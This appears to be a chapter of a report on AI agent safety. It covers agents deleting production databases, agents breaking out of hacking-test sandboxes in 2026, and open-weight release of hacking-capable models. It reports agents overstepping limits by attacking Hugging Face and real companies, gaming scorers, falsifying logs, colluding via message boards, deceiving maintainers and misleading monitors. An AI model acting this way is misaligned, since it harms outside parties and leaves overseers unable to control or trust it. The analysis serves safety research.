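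The cloud provider, Railway, gave its own account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent had found an access token, a password for programs, on the user's computer. The token gave access to everything in the account, although Railway also offered tokens with narrower access. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the agent sent its command directly to Railway's programming interface, which deleted volumes immediately. Railway recovered the data from off-site backups kept for disasters such as the loss of a data centre.

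PocketOS could not have counted on this. Eleven days earlier, another Railway customer had deleted the wrong volume with the same command and asked whether any copy survived. A Railway employee replied in that thread, antjanlaban's *Postgress volume lost*, that the deletion was immediate and permanent. After the PocketOS accident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface, but the delay still doesn't cover data deleted from inside a database. When a customer who had lost data that way asked for the same kind of recovery, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, Railway replied that these were "two very different scenarios".

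In October 2026, the Swedish edition of the television show *The Challenge* reportedly lost its finished season weeks before release. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* relays a newspaper's claim, based on unnamed sources, that an AI agent deleted the season, but the broadcaster blamed "the human factor." The backup system had failed, so the producers had to edit the season again from the surviving raw footage.

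| Incident | Backup or rollback | What limited the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Available, though the agent denied it | Replit's ordinary rollback |
| Grigorev's courses, February 2026 | Deleted with the database | A copy held by AWS, restored after 24 hours |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Deleted with the database | Railway's off-site disaster backups |
| *The Challenge*, October 2026 | Failed | Surviving raw footage, which needed months of editing |

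For Grigorev and PocketOS, the agent's permissions covered both the data and the backups, so the backups were not independent of the data. Both recovered from copies that neither the agent nor the customer could reach. Grigorev has since set up backups that Terraform doesn't control. Every night an automated process builds a new database from the latest backup and checks that it can read the data, much as a chemical plant tests a relief valve.

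These cases show that having a backup is not enough, but they can't show how often backups fail, because successful restorations go unreported. In another case, from July 2026, a developer recovered only part of the data after Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, according to Antipov (2026), in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame").

### Actions that nobody can undo

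*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's own working memory, which its user can always roll back, from its effects on the world, which the user can only partly reverse. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, list three conditions for restoring something exactly. Someone must have a full record of its earlier state. The user must be able to restore it without anyone else's help. No outsider can have seen the change, received it or acted on it.

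Grigorev's database failed the second condition, because he needed AWS to restore it. Leaked data fails the third. If an agent publishes a customer's medical records, deleting the page doesn't erase what readers have already learned. A leaked password is less serious, because its owner can change it. A sent email is also out of the sender's control, and a follow-up apology doesn't retract it.

Payments and other actions can be harder to reverse than they look. If an agent orders the wrong machine part, the supplier might refund the money, but the factory may have stood idle for a week waiting for the right one. If an agent turns off a freezer full of vaccines and they spoil, turning it back on doesn't make them usable again.

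Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can use, such as tools for editing files or sending messages. They labelled 203 as able to change something, and put 115 of those in the least reversible class and only 31 in the class that allows exact restoration. The labels are drafts, and the counts don't reflect how often agents use each tool. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance, 75 of the 148 ratings matched the draft and 67 were more pessimistic. The categories seem hard to apply even for the people who designed them, so an ordinary user probably can't tell at a glance which actions are safe to try.

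Even looking something up can be irreversible. An agent that has read a private file could put the file's contents into a web address, and visiting that address would send them to whoever runs the site. Least privilege therefore has to cover what an agent can read and where it can connect, as well as what it can delete.

### Speed and the time to notice

The harm from a continuing mistake is roughly how fast the agent acts multiplied by how long it takes someone to stop it. That harm is limited to what the agent can access, which is another reason for narrow permissions.

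In September 2026 a developer claimed in a since-deleted Reddit post that Claude Code had wiped 48,218 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine*. That is about 468 files a second. Suppose a company is willing to lose at most 1,000 files.

| Rate of deletion | Time to lose 1,000 files | Files lost in one minute |
|---|---|---|
| A person, one file every two seconds | 33 minutes | 30 |
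| An agent, 10 files a second | 100 seconds | 600 |
| An agent, 468 files a second | 2.1 seconds | About 28,000 |
| Ten such agents with the same fault | 0.2 seconds | About 280,000 |

A colleague who happens to walk by after 20 minutes can stop a careless person before the harm exceeds the limit, but nobody can reliably stop the faster agent within two seconds. If a new model works ten times as fast, the company has to detect mistakes ten times as quickly to keep the same limit on harm, even if the model makes no more mistakes than before. In the PocketOS accident, a single command did all the damage, so detection would have come too late however fast it was.

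A company can slow down the dangerous actions instead. If it allows at most 100 deletions a minute, it has ten minutes to notice a mistake before it loses 1,000 files. But a legitimate clean-up of 48,000 files would then take eight hours. Delaying permanent deletion, as Railway now does, disrupts legitimate work much less, because the agent can delete files at any speed and the user has two days to recover them.

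Slow detection still causes losses, because people keep working in the meantime and restoring an old copy erases what they did. Imagine that an agent corrupts a shop's database at 10 o'clock and the shop takes 50 orders an hour. If someone notices after six minutes, restoring the 10 o'clock copy erases about five orders. After six hours, it erases 300. Waghmare and Sufi saw the same problem when they restored old copies of files that someone had edited after the agent. A more careful method preserved later edits if they were in different paragraphs from the agent's, but it couldn't resolve cases where both had changed the same text.

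The Singapore companion report includes a principle of "interruptibility", under which people should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent at any point, and the agent should be unable to tamper with the controls. The report cites proposals for a graduated response that starts with a cap on how often the agent can use its tools and ends with a permanent shutdown. It also cites Google Cloud's suggestion of "agent undo stacks", which group an agent's actions so that a user can reverse them all at once.

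These controls are for agents that malfunction or that someone has misused or compromised. The companion report does not address agents that work as built and effectively pursue the wrong goals. Such an agent might hide what it had done, which would lengthen the delay before anyone noticed. It might also act on systems outside its sandbox, as several agents did in 2026, and its user would have no backups of those systems to restore.

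### Do people check what agents do?

Rollback is useful only if somebody notices the mistake, and the developer with 100 tasks saves time only if they check them. Boeing similarly assumed that pilots would notice a failure, and the evidence on whether people who supervise agents notice mistakes is mixed.

Requiring a person to approve each risky action produces a lot of requests. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded tasks in which nobody was attacking the agent. If the agent had asked before every action that the user might not be able to reverse exactly, it would have made 1,904 requests, or about 1.6 per task. Someone supervising agents that complete 200 such tasks a day would get about 315 requests, nearly all of them for legitimate actions.

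According to the Singapore companion report, Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity have warned US officials about approval fatigue, in which people get so used to approval requests that they grant them without looking. Anthropic found that experienced users let agents act without approval more often than new users do, but also interrupt them more often. This may be sensible, since experienced users may have learned when to step in. It fits the approach Patil and colleagues recommended. But users can interrupt only what they notice in time, and the finding doesn't show how many serious mistakes they miss.

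Grigorev interrupted his agent once, when he saw it creating far too many resources. When it later proposed the "destroy" command, its explanation sounded logical and he let it continue. He now reads every Terraform plan and runs the commands himself. GoEx was supposed to make this kind of advance checking unnecessary.

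## AI models that got out of test environments in 2026

Users of coding agents often run them in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to stop a program from affecting anything outside it. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, also use sandboxes for riskier tests, in which they ask a model to do something dangerous, such as breaking into a computer, to find out how well it can. In 2026, several models went on to break into other people's computers.

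### Why testers switch off the safeguards

Released models usually come with filters that block help with hacking. A test with the filters on would partly measure the filters, so testers turn them off to see what the model itself can do. OpenAI (2026) said it ran its hacking tests this way, inside "a highly isolated environment", to estimate its models' full ability. If nothing the model does can reach anyone, its bad behavior can't hurt anyone, and the developer learns about the danger before release.

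OpenAI relied on a sandbox to limit harm during a hacking test, and gave up a lot of prevention by running the model without the released product's instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a later experiment that measured how often a model compromised computer systems during the same test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with those instructions and software. Without them, OpenAI may have depended on its sandbox about 100 times as often. It could perhaps have kept some of these measures, since telling a model to stay within the exercise doesn't obviously hide how well it can hack.

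### The attack on Hugging Face

In OpenAI's test ExploitGym, an agent must use a known weakness in a piece of software to retrieve hidden data. In early July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, intending them to work alone and without internet access. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI to write it.

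Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other came from those 198. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. The agents all used the same internal service to install software, and one of them began leaving messages there for the others. About 1,200 agents joined this message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days.

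Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden data. But they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained it, so they tried to learn how the scorer worked to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for records of other runs of the test. About 700 agents joined the attack. They ran code on 41 of the company's servers, took login credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code, according to OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI's scorer never checked how an agent had found its answer, so the attack couldn't have improved the agents' scores.

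Many agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. A few refused to take part. One agent hesitated over doing "unauthorized real infrastructure harm", but went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off the agents' access on 13 July. OpenAI's security team noticed unusual activity only on 19 July. By then agents had turned to OpenAI's own computers and gained administrator control of a research cluster.

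### Tests that reached the internet

Nine days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had also broken into real systems. Anthropic added a fourth incident in its longer assessment in September. All four happened in hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open.

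| Claude model | What it did outside the test |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software on PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python programs. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used one system's leaked credentials to enter a security company's database. |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. |
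| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped when it recognised that they were real. |
| An early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. |

Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. It later concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the computer outputs from its incident one at a time, the copies judged 79 percent of them to be signs of real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment in its reasoning about 1 percent of the time.

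The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave its agents internet access because they needed to download tools and a human attacker would have access too. In July it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions against real people or organisations, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

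In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used its accounts. AISI found no resulting harm.

A model can also bother outsiders without hacking anything. In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip went to spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

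### Setup errors, defeated barriers and slow detection

Anthropic's four incidents began with a setup error that left out an intended barrier. OpenAI later reported that its models had reached the internet through a similar mistake by Irregular, a company that tests models for it. Better checks can prevent such errors, but they wouldn't have helped AISI, which chose its settings deliberately. AISI admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. Boeing made a similar mistake when it strengthened the 737 MAX's software but kept the old hazard rating.

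OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents got out by combining several flaws in the package service. Nobody had known about these flaws, so a checklist could not have included them.

Slow detection made both kinds of failure worse.

| Incident | How long before the developer or tester noticed |
|---|---|
| AISI's exercise | Up to three days |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Eight days after the break-in began |
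| False police tip | About two months, including the time to report it |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | About seven months |

OpenAI had several earlier chances to intervene. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken over the package service, so they took it offline and later rebuilt it. The response leaders didn't understand why the message board mattered. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents had a new message board the next day.

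Once inside Hugging Face, the agents went from running code in one place to controlling several groups of servers in under 13 hours. At that speed, an alert that arrives after eight days does little to limit the harm. OpenAI found that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. The agent might have continued for longer if it had used an ordinary connection.

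### A barrier that depends on what it contains

A sandbox has no fixed worst case, unlike the steel enclosure around a Boeing 787 battery, which has to contain a fixed amount of energy and a fire that can't search for a weak weld. The sandbox has to withstand anything the model inside can try, and a more capable model can try more. A successful test with last year's model is therefore weak evidence about this year's. Capability also affects both sides of the bowtie, because the skill that gets a model past the barrier makes it more dangerous outside, whereas a battery fire doesn't get hotter because its enclosure has failed.

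Where no barrier worked, the harm depended on what the model did. Anthropic's internal research model stopped its attack once it identified its targets as real, but that may have been luck, because it usually kept attacking when Anthropic re-ran it from points in the same transcript. Reminders to stay within the task were also unreliable. Mythos 5 stopped 90 percent of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and 40 percent of the time when the reminder came three steps earlier.

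AISI hadn't told its agents to avoid deceiving people, because such instructions hadn't clearly been necessary for models trained to behave well. Relying on a model's good behaviour in this way is a form of preventing failure, not of limiting its harm. A barrier is only needed when the model behaves badly, so one that works only when the model behaves well adds no protection. AISI (2026) now says that test environments must prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

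Monitoring can depend on the model too. Anthropic tried out a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the fact, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that the environment was simulated. (Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught the same behaviour.)

At OpenAI, agents also tried to falsify the record of their actions to fool the scorer. METR found falsified commands in about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined. These were all small tests, but METR couldn't rule out better-hidden falsifications. OpenAI reported that no attempt it observed had affected the logs its monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, since METR says the transcripts OpenAI gave it contained altered outputs.

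Therefore, if one agent can interfere with the sandbox, the log and the monitor, they aren't independent safeguards in the sense the tunnel engineers needed.

### One failure in 10,000

Suppose a barrier fails once in 10,000 runs. A tester who does 100 runs will probably never see it fail, but one who does a million should expect about 100 failures.

AI companies work at this scale. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. It found three incidents involving six runs, or about 1 run in 23,500. At that rate, a million such runs would produce about 43 attacks on real systems. This estimate is rough because the rate depends on both how often the test setup was wrong and how the model behaved when it was. AISI's agents all had internet access, and 1 in 12 of their runs went wrong.

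Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other incident as serious. The size of that search helps explain why detection was slow. A first automatic pass still left 9.2 million transcripts, which Anthropic had to use Claude to review.

The multiplication also assumes that one run's failure doesn't affect another. Suppose 10,000 agents work at the same time, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out alone. If they can't communicate, one should escape on average. If they share a message board, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one finds a way out and posts it for the rest, so the average number of escapes could be over 6,000.

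In July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to find information that would help the others. METR concluded that the agents together reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone.

### What the testers changed

OpenAI paused some of its training, shut down the internal model that had led the attack, and locked away its weights, the numbers that make up the model. The company now monitors the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in training or tests. After the most severe alerts, responders have to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

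AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. It resumed most of its testing at the start of October, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and changing how it designs tests, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Anthropic set new requirements for its outside partners. In October it also suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

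Removing internet access is the simplest of these changes and probably the most effective. Anthropic believes that its four incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. But offline tests are less realistic, because real attackers have internet access.

An offline environment is still a barrier that a model can attack, though. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, describes how the company built one and then had its strongest models look for holes in it. OpenAI says they found escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks, among other things. It is much better to find such holes this way than in another company's servers. But the exercise only tests the barrier against today's strongest models, so OpenAI will have to repeat it for each new one.

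### Better behaviour, or a better guess about the test

Newer models also seem to try to leave test environments less often. When Anthropic re-created the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 each did so about 30 percent of the time. In another test, which used a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

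That is an improvement by a factor of about 13, but if Anthropic ran 13 times as many agents, the number of attempts would return to its original level.

It is also hard to know what the lower rates mean, because models increasingly suspect that someone is testing them. A pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96 percent of cases in a British government test. AISI reported this in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Suppose a model suspects a test 96 times in 100 and always behaves well when it does. If it leaves the sandbox three times in 100, it must be leaving on three of the four occasions when it suspects nothing. (The real figures come from different tests, so nobody can combine them this way for Mythos 5.2.)

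A model's suspicion that it is in a test could also push the results the other way, making the model look worse than it is, because a model that would never attack a real company might reasonably attack a simulated one. In Anthropic's simulation, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

The evidence on Mythos 5 doesn't fit that generous reading. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that it is in a simulation. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious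 Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models did better because of training or because they were aware of the test.

When deciding how strong a sandbox has to be, it is safer to ignore the improvement until someone can tell the two explanations apart.

### Was the attack foreseeable?

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026).

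OpenAI's reports support both sides. The company attributed the attack to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", including impossible tasks and persistent models. The agents used flaws that even the maker of the package service hadn't known about, and an accident can look much more predictable in hindsight.

But the state can make a reasonable argument without showing that OpenAI should have foreseen those particular flaws. Agents had already reached the internet in May and taken over the package service in June, so when OpenAI restarted the tests in July, it had good reason to expect its barrier to fail a third time, even if it couldn't predict how. OpenAI has conceded that, with hindsight, some early signs should have led it to respond sooner.

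### Did it matter, if so little harm was done?

A defender of the tests could point out that the damage was small. The attack on Hugging Face didn't affect OpenAI's customer data. PyPI removed the malicious software within an hour, and Anthropic thinks that all 15 systems that installed it belonged to security companies that scan new software for threats. AISI's agents didn't trick anyone into accepting their code. Developers also learned what their models would do before releasing anything more capable, and software makers could repair flaws that criminals might otherwise have found. AISI argues that it exists to uncover this kind of model behaviour.

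This is a good argument for running such tests, but a weaker one for relying on their barriers. Much of what limited the harm happened outside the sandboxes. Hugging Face's security team cut off the agents, PyPI took down the package, and a maintainer read the code carefully. None of them had agreed to safeguard someone else's experiment. AISI acknowledges that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on human vigilance, and Opus 4.7 did delete a real company's records.

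The agents also had narrow aims. OpenAI's agents were trying to get a better score on a test, and METR did not investigate whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. So the small harm is weak evidence of what a similar escape could do if the agents had a more damaging aim. One of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence and thought it might be the last one.

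Measuring hacking skill didn't require real victims, since agents can attack offline copies of real software. But the incidents did expose a gap in Anthropic's earlier tests, which had never included a hacking exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the rules. Anthropic's pre-release tests now include a misconfigured exercise that can only be solved by breaking the rules.

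## Releasing AI models with hacking skills while defenders prepare

A developer that releases an AI model with hacking skills can try to keep criminals from misusing it, but some will probably misuse it anyway. How much harm they do then depends on how well other people have protected their computers. Several writers argue that society should rely more on such protection and less on denying everyone access to dangerous skills. The argument predates modern AI, and each of its main proponents attaches conditions.

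### Anticipation and resilience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky contrasted anticipation, which means preventing harm, with resilience, which means recovering from harm and learning from it. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter about the Three Mile Island accident, Wildavsky (1979) objected to the demand that nobody try a new technology until its safety is certain. He argued that people learn what is dangerous largely by trying things, and that a society that spends its money guarding against every imaginable danger has less left for the dangers that actually occur.

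Wildavsky, in *Searching for Safety* (1988), accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm but thought resilience was usually better. The sociologist James Short explains the rule in his review of the book, *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990). Wildavsky preferred anticipation only when people can predict the danger well and know what to do about it. If they lack either, he thought their precautions could easily do more harm than good. Resilience needs less foresight, but Aaron and Adam Wildavsky write in an Econlib article that it requires large reserves of wealth, knowledge, organisation and communication, which people can use on problems they didn't expect.

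Wildavsky also saw limits to resilience. In the 1979 letter, he wrote that relying on resilience alone would overload people's ability to respond, so society should still guard against the most likely or most dangerous evils. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) thought that if the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they couldn't recover.

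Short criticized Wildavsky for adding up benefits and harms across society while saying little about who got which, though the people hurt by an experiment may not be the ones who gain from it. Short also criticized his reliance on backups, which help only if they don't fail together.

By 2026, developers could predict fairly well that AI models would find flaws in software, and the remedy, repairing the flaws, was well known. So even Wildavsky's rule favours repairing them before criminals can exploit them. The rule doesn't settle whether developers should hold back the models while defenders make the repairs.

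### What the later authors added

Marchant and Stevens (2017), in *Resilience*, applied the idea to new technologies in general. They matched a different method of governance to each of four examples. Regulators could estimate the risks of a new chemical in advance, courts could make driverless car companies pay for accidents, and society could handle AI mainly through resilience. But they wanted strict precaution for research that makes flu viruses more contagious or more deadly, because an escape could be catastrophic and irreversible.

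Marchant and Stevens recommended resilience for AI because they considered the danger from superintelligent AI too distant to justify giving up AI's benefits. They proposed watching for early signs of harm and building in "kill switches". They also insisted that people prepare such measures beforehand, and said that strong resilience would reduce the need for precaution. So a government that relaxes its precautions before it has built resilience is not following their advice.

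In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue for preparing because, as training gets cheaper, more people can build a dangerous model and governments will find it harder to monitor them all. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later a company offered to match its performance for a tenth of that. Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the harm from a given AI capability once a given number of people have it.

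"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" divides adaptation to AI into avoidance, defence and remedy. Suppose criminals use AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving up their passwords. The company could make its staff's contact details harder to find, which is avoidance. It could train staff to spot the emails and limit who can open sensitive files, which is defence. A remedy reduces the damage after the criminals get in, for instance by planting false documents among the real ones.

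All of these measures count as mitigation if the event at the centre of the bowtie is "criminals get the model", but if it is "criminals steal the files", only the remedy counts as mitigation and the company still has to prevent the theft.

Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to safeguards on the models. They warn that AI may change faster than institutions can respond, and that some damage may be permanent. Society took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Cars are a more encouraging case. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi's shorter version for general readers, notes that road deaths began to fall around 1970 even as the number of vehicles grew. Seat belts, airbags, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving all helped. But deaths had risen for much of the century before then.

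In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) urged policymakers to reject "nonproliferation", meaning policies that limit how many people can get powerful AI. They argued that the knowledge is already widespread and that malicious people will ignore licensing rules. In their view, restrictions would also leave the world dependent on a few models, so one flaw could affect every user. They added that one leak can defeat defences that assume nobody dangerous has the technology.

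For hacking, they made this advice conditional, writing that automated searches for software flaws tend to favour defenders, so restricting them would be counterproductive unless that balance changes. This is a plausible starting assumption, since a software company can search its own code before releasing it. They also admitted that promoting open models could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and advised policymakers to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course.

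*AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects the view that AI is merely a new tool, but says the policies of those who hold it may be right anyway. It argues that, because AI is so unusual, the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries improve their attacks. So people who disagree about how dangerous AI will become can still agree on strengthening defences.

### Fifty organisations get there first

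By April 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on the 7th that the company did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic instead gave access to technology companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, to the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It also offered them up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

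The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in the operating system OpenBSD was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a computer just by connecting to it. Another had been in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video, for 16 years. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the flaw.

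Defenders got a head start, which was the purpose of the project according to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*. Some partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement. By 2 June, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 organisations. In October, it let qualifying security professionals apply for one of three levels of access to its newer models.

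Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until somebody repairs it, though. If each of the 10,000 flaws takes an engineer two days to check and fix, that is 20,000 working days, or about 80 years of work for one person. Split among 50 large organisations, it is less than two years of one person's work each, which they can probably manage. Two volunteers who maintain a program in their evenings are in a much worse position, even if it has only 50 flaws.

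### Defences have to spread faster than the skill

Once a repair is written, everybody who uses the program still has to install it. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that, after repairs became available, organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. About 8 percent were still open after a year. If every organisation had worked at the same steady pace, only about 1 percent would have been left by then, so some are evidently much slower than others.

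Adaptation works if owners receive a repair before criminals have a model that can find the flaw. For example, defenders might get a new model first and need three months to find and repair a flaw. The table shows how long different owners would be exposed, depending on when criminals get a model that can find the same flaw.

| Owner | Time to install the repair | Exposed if criminals get the skill after seven months | Exposed if they get it after three months |
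|---|---|---|---|
| Online service that updates automatically | 1 week | Not at all | 1 week |
| Ordinary company | 2 months | Not at all | 2 months |
| Hospital that has to test updates on its equipment | 1 year | 8 months | 1 year |
| Owner of a device whose maker has closed | Never | Indefinitely | Indefinitely |

The longer head start protects the ordinary company, but it shortens the hospital's exposure by only a third and doesn't help the owner of the abandoned device, who needs to replace it or disconnect it from the internet. If each new generation of models spreads faster than the last, more owners will be left exposed like the hospital, even if they are as careful as before.

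A repair can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed and then attack people who haven't installed the new one. A model that is good at finding flaws should also be good at making this comparison. Once the repair is public, owners who are slow to install it may have less time than the table suggests.

AI could speed up defenders too, since it can write and test repairs. Bernardi and colleagues hoped that the newest models would fix flaws faster than older, widely available ones could exploit them. But AI can't easily shorten every delay. For example, a hospital may have to wait for a quiet night to restart a scanner, even when the update is ready.

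### Kimi K3.1 Pro

When Anthropic runs a model on its own computers, it can suspend a customer's account or add a new filter. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control, because anyone can copy the weights and run or modify the model privately. The recalls and kill switches that Marchant and Stevens recommended don't work on copies the developer can't access.

Moonshot, a Beijing company, publishes the weights of its Kimi models. British and American government testers found that the earlier Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models at the hardest hacking tasks. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target in 41 tasks that used flaws in part of the Chrome browser, while the best comparison models did so in 20 on average. (The testers had turned off the American models'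 safeguards.) But Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks.

Moonshot tried to remove some of the hacking skill itself from its next model. According to InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site relaying a Reuters report, the company removed cybersecurity data from both the training text and the practice tasks, while trying to preserve the model's general programming ability. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the result on a test of finding and exploiting flaws.

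| Model | Score on Moonshot's hacking test |
|---|---|
| Previous model | 33% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |

The new model would have gained 57.5 points over the old one, but the removal cut that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. That is a real reduction, and it probably lost Moonshot some business, since companies also pay for help with security. Removing much more would be hard without making the model worse at programming, because finding a flaw in a program mostly takes an understanding of how the program works, which is what programmers want from the model.

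Removing knowledge from a model should at least last longer than training it to refuse. People with the weights can easily undo refusal training, but Bernardi and colleagues think removed knowledge is harder to restore. Someone could still train the published model on hacking examples, and Moonshot would have no way to stop them.

Moonshot announced the model on 23 October and offered it through its own apps at first. The weights followed on 4 November, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, pointed out that until then nobody outside the company could check its figures. Twelve days is also very little time for defenders to prepare, though they had known for months that such models were coming. Measured from Anthropic's April announcement, they had nearly seven months. (That assumes Kimi K3.1 Pro is about as good at hacking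 as Mythos Preview was, which the scores here can't establish.)

### Should developers publish the weights?

Moonshot says it doesn't want to publish weights that would extend what AI can do in hacking. The idea is that a model adds little danger if attackers can already use a stronger one. This is reasonable but incomplete, because the stronger models come with filters, accounts and staff who watch for misuse. A criminal might well prefer a slightly weaker model that nobody can take away. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes a warning that the growing hacking skills of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

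Moonshot also argues that open weights let more organisations check their own software. Anthropic gave the best tools to defenders it had chosen, most of them large. A regional hospital or a small software company in Kenya was unlikely to be among them, though it would benefit when Microsoft or Apple repaired something it used. Some organisations can't send their code to an outside company for legal or security reasons, but they can run an open model on their own computers. Open weights also reduce dependence on a few closed models. Narayanan and Kapoor compare that dependence to the shared reliance on Microsoft Windows that let worms spread in the 2000s.

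Critics of open models can reply that a small hospital probably won't use one to inspect its software, because it has nobody to run the model or fix the flaws it finds, while a criminal needs only one flaw in one of many targets. But criminals can also use closed models by stealing an account or buying access from a reseller, so keeping the weights closed gives only imperfect control over who uses a model.

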